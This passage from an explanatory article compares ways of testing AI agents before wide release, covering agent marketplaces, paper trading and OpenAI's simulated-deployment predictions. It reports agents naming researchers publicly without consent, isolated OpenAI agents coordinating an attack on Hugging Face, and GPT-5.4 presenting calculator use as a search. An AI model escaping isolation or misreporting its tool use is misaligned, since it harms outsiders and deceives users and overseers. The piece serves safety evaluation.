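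The researchers limited the possible harm by using isolated machines and, in one case, a fictional owner with invented bank details. Even so, one agent published a document on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, that named six researchers without their consent.

A test in July 2026 did far more harm. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a hacking evaluation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A test environment connected to real systems is already a deployment and needs the same limits and monitoring.

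### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a live trial in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated on the messaging service Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The employees met to exchange the goods.

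The trial was also an experiment with four parallel markets. Only one led to real exchanges, and participants did not know which until they had rated the results, so they had a reason to take all four seriously. Running four markets let Anthropic repeat what happens only once in ordinary trade. Two markets, including the real one, ran entirely on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

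An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. They are also an example of interference. A pilot that upgraded only some sellers would measure a gain of $2.68 per item, mostly at buyers' expense. If buyers then got the better model too, sellers would keep only about 23 cents of that gain, assuming the two effects simply add up.

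People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair, compared with 4.05 for Opus users. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A staged release that relies on complaints could therefore expand to more users while the agent steadily costs people money.

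The participants were volunteers from one company who dealt with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. The results might have been quite different with fraudulent sellers or attempts to manipulate the agents.

### Trading with virtual money

On the Moscow Exchange, 50 teams each received a million virtual roubles for their AI agents to trade, limited to 20 shares. *Мосбиржа впервые протестировала торговлю с помощью ИИ-агентов*, an article on the Russian business site RB.RU that cites the newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the agents made more than 17,000 trades in two weeks and only five finished with a profit. The most active agent made more than 2,500 trades and came last.

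Most of the agents beat the exchange's main index, but so would an agent that never traded, so the index must have fallen. That agent would have finished around sixth out of 50. The trial is therefore weak evidence of trading skill.

The experts in the article worry that similar agents could all sell at once and cause a crash. Trading with virtual money cannot test this because the sales do not lower the real price, even if all 50 agents sell everything on the same morning.

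A live trial with a few agents in a large market can't show the effects of widespread adoption, even if it uses real money. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a trial in which language models traded by themselves in live foreign exchange markets, with Alibaba's Qwen earning the most. A few agents trade far too little to move a major currency, so such a trial measures each model's decisions when adoption is close to zero.

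### Predictions checked after release

Few developers have published predictions of an AI system's behaviour and then compared them with what happened. OpenAI did this for models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user message. They had the new model write the next reply, then used another model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the predictions before looking at the real results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the predictions for earlier models in hindsight.

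They measured the error as

max(predicted rate / actual rate, actual rate / predicted rate)

so a prediction that is twice or half the true rate has an error of 2. The median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2.

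The method was better than OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among categories that both methods covered and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

The simulation had more difficulty beating a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it did better in 8. This result is more useful because large changes matter most, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

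Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by the simulation itself from errors caused by changes in what users wrote. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release and compared the misbehaviour rates with the real ones. To measure the second, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users' messages with its replies to the previous model's users. The simulation itself caused most of the largest errors, and without its mistakes the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5.

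This is some of the best evidence on whether a simulated result still holds when people change their behaviour, and it is fairly encouraging. But it covers chat users moving between similar models over a few months. Competing traders have a much stronger reason to adapt when a new agent arrives.

The method treats each conversation separately, so it cannot reveal systemic failures. It also cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's reported volume, such behaviour could still occur up to about 12,500 times a day. OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents by having another language model imitate the agents' tools. A similar test of a negotiating agent would need to imitate the other side realistically, including how it changes its offers in response to the agent.

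### Which failures each approach can catch

| Approach | Failures it can catch | Failures it tends to miss | Who could be harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated market with agents that react | Cascades at any level of adoption, and responses to rare shocks | Failures that depend on behaviour the simulator gets wrong | Nobody, if no agent can reach a real system |
| Replayed conversations | Common misbehaviour by one agent | Rare failures and those between agents | Nobody, if private data stay protected and tools are simulated |
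| Paper trading | Poor decisions on current prices | Anything caused by the agent's effect on others | Nobody |
| Small live trial | Misuse, slow failures and surprises from real people | Failures that need many agents | Participants, and outsiders whom the agents can reach |
| Canary release | Crashes and faults in the live software | Harm that also affects the comparison group | The first users and everyone they deal with |
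| Cluster-randomised rollout | Cascades within a group | Effects that spread between groups | Everyone in the chosen groups |

Monitoring after full release, which UN rules will require for driverless cars, can still catch failures that all the earlier methods missed, but by then everyone is exposed to them.

An operator can also use measurements from a live stage to correct the simulation before the next stage begins. Suppose the simulated market predicts that shocks will grow by a factor of 1.14 at 10% adoption, but the operator measures 1.25. The feedback factor at that stage is then 0.2 instead of 0.125. At full adoption it would be 2, and the tipping point would come at 50% adoption instead of 80%. The operator can learn this while a 1% shock still causes a fall of only 1.25%. The measured growth is about 9% above the prediction, more than a 5% measurement error could explain, so the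 operator should stay at 10% adoption and correct the simulation before widening the release.
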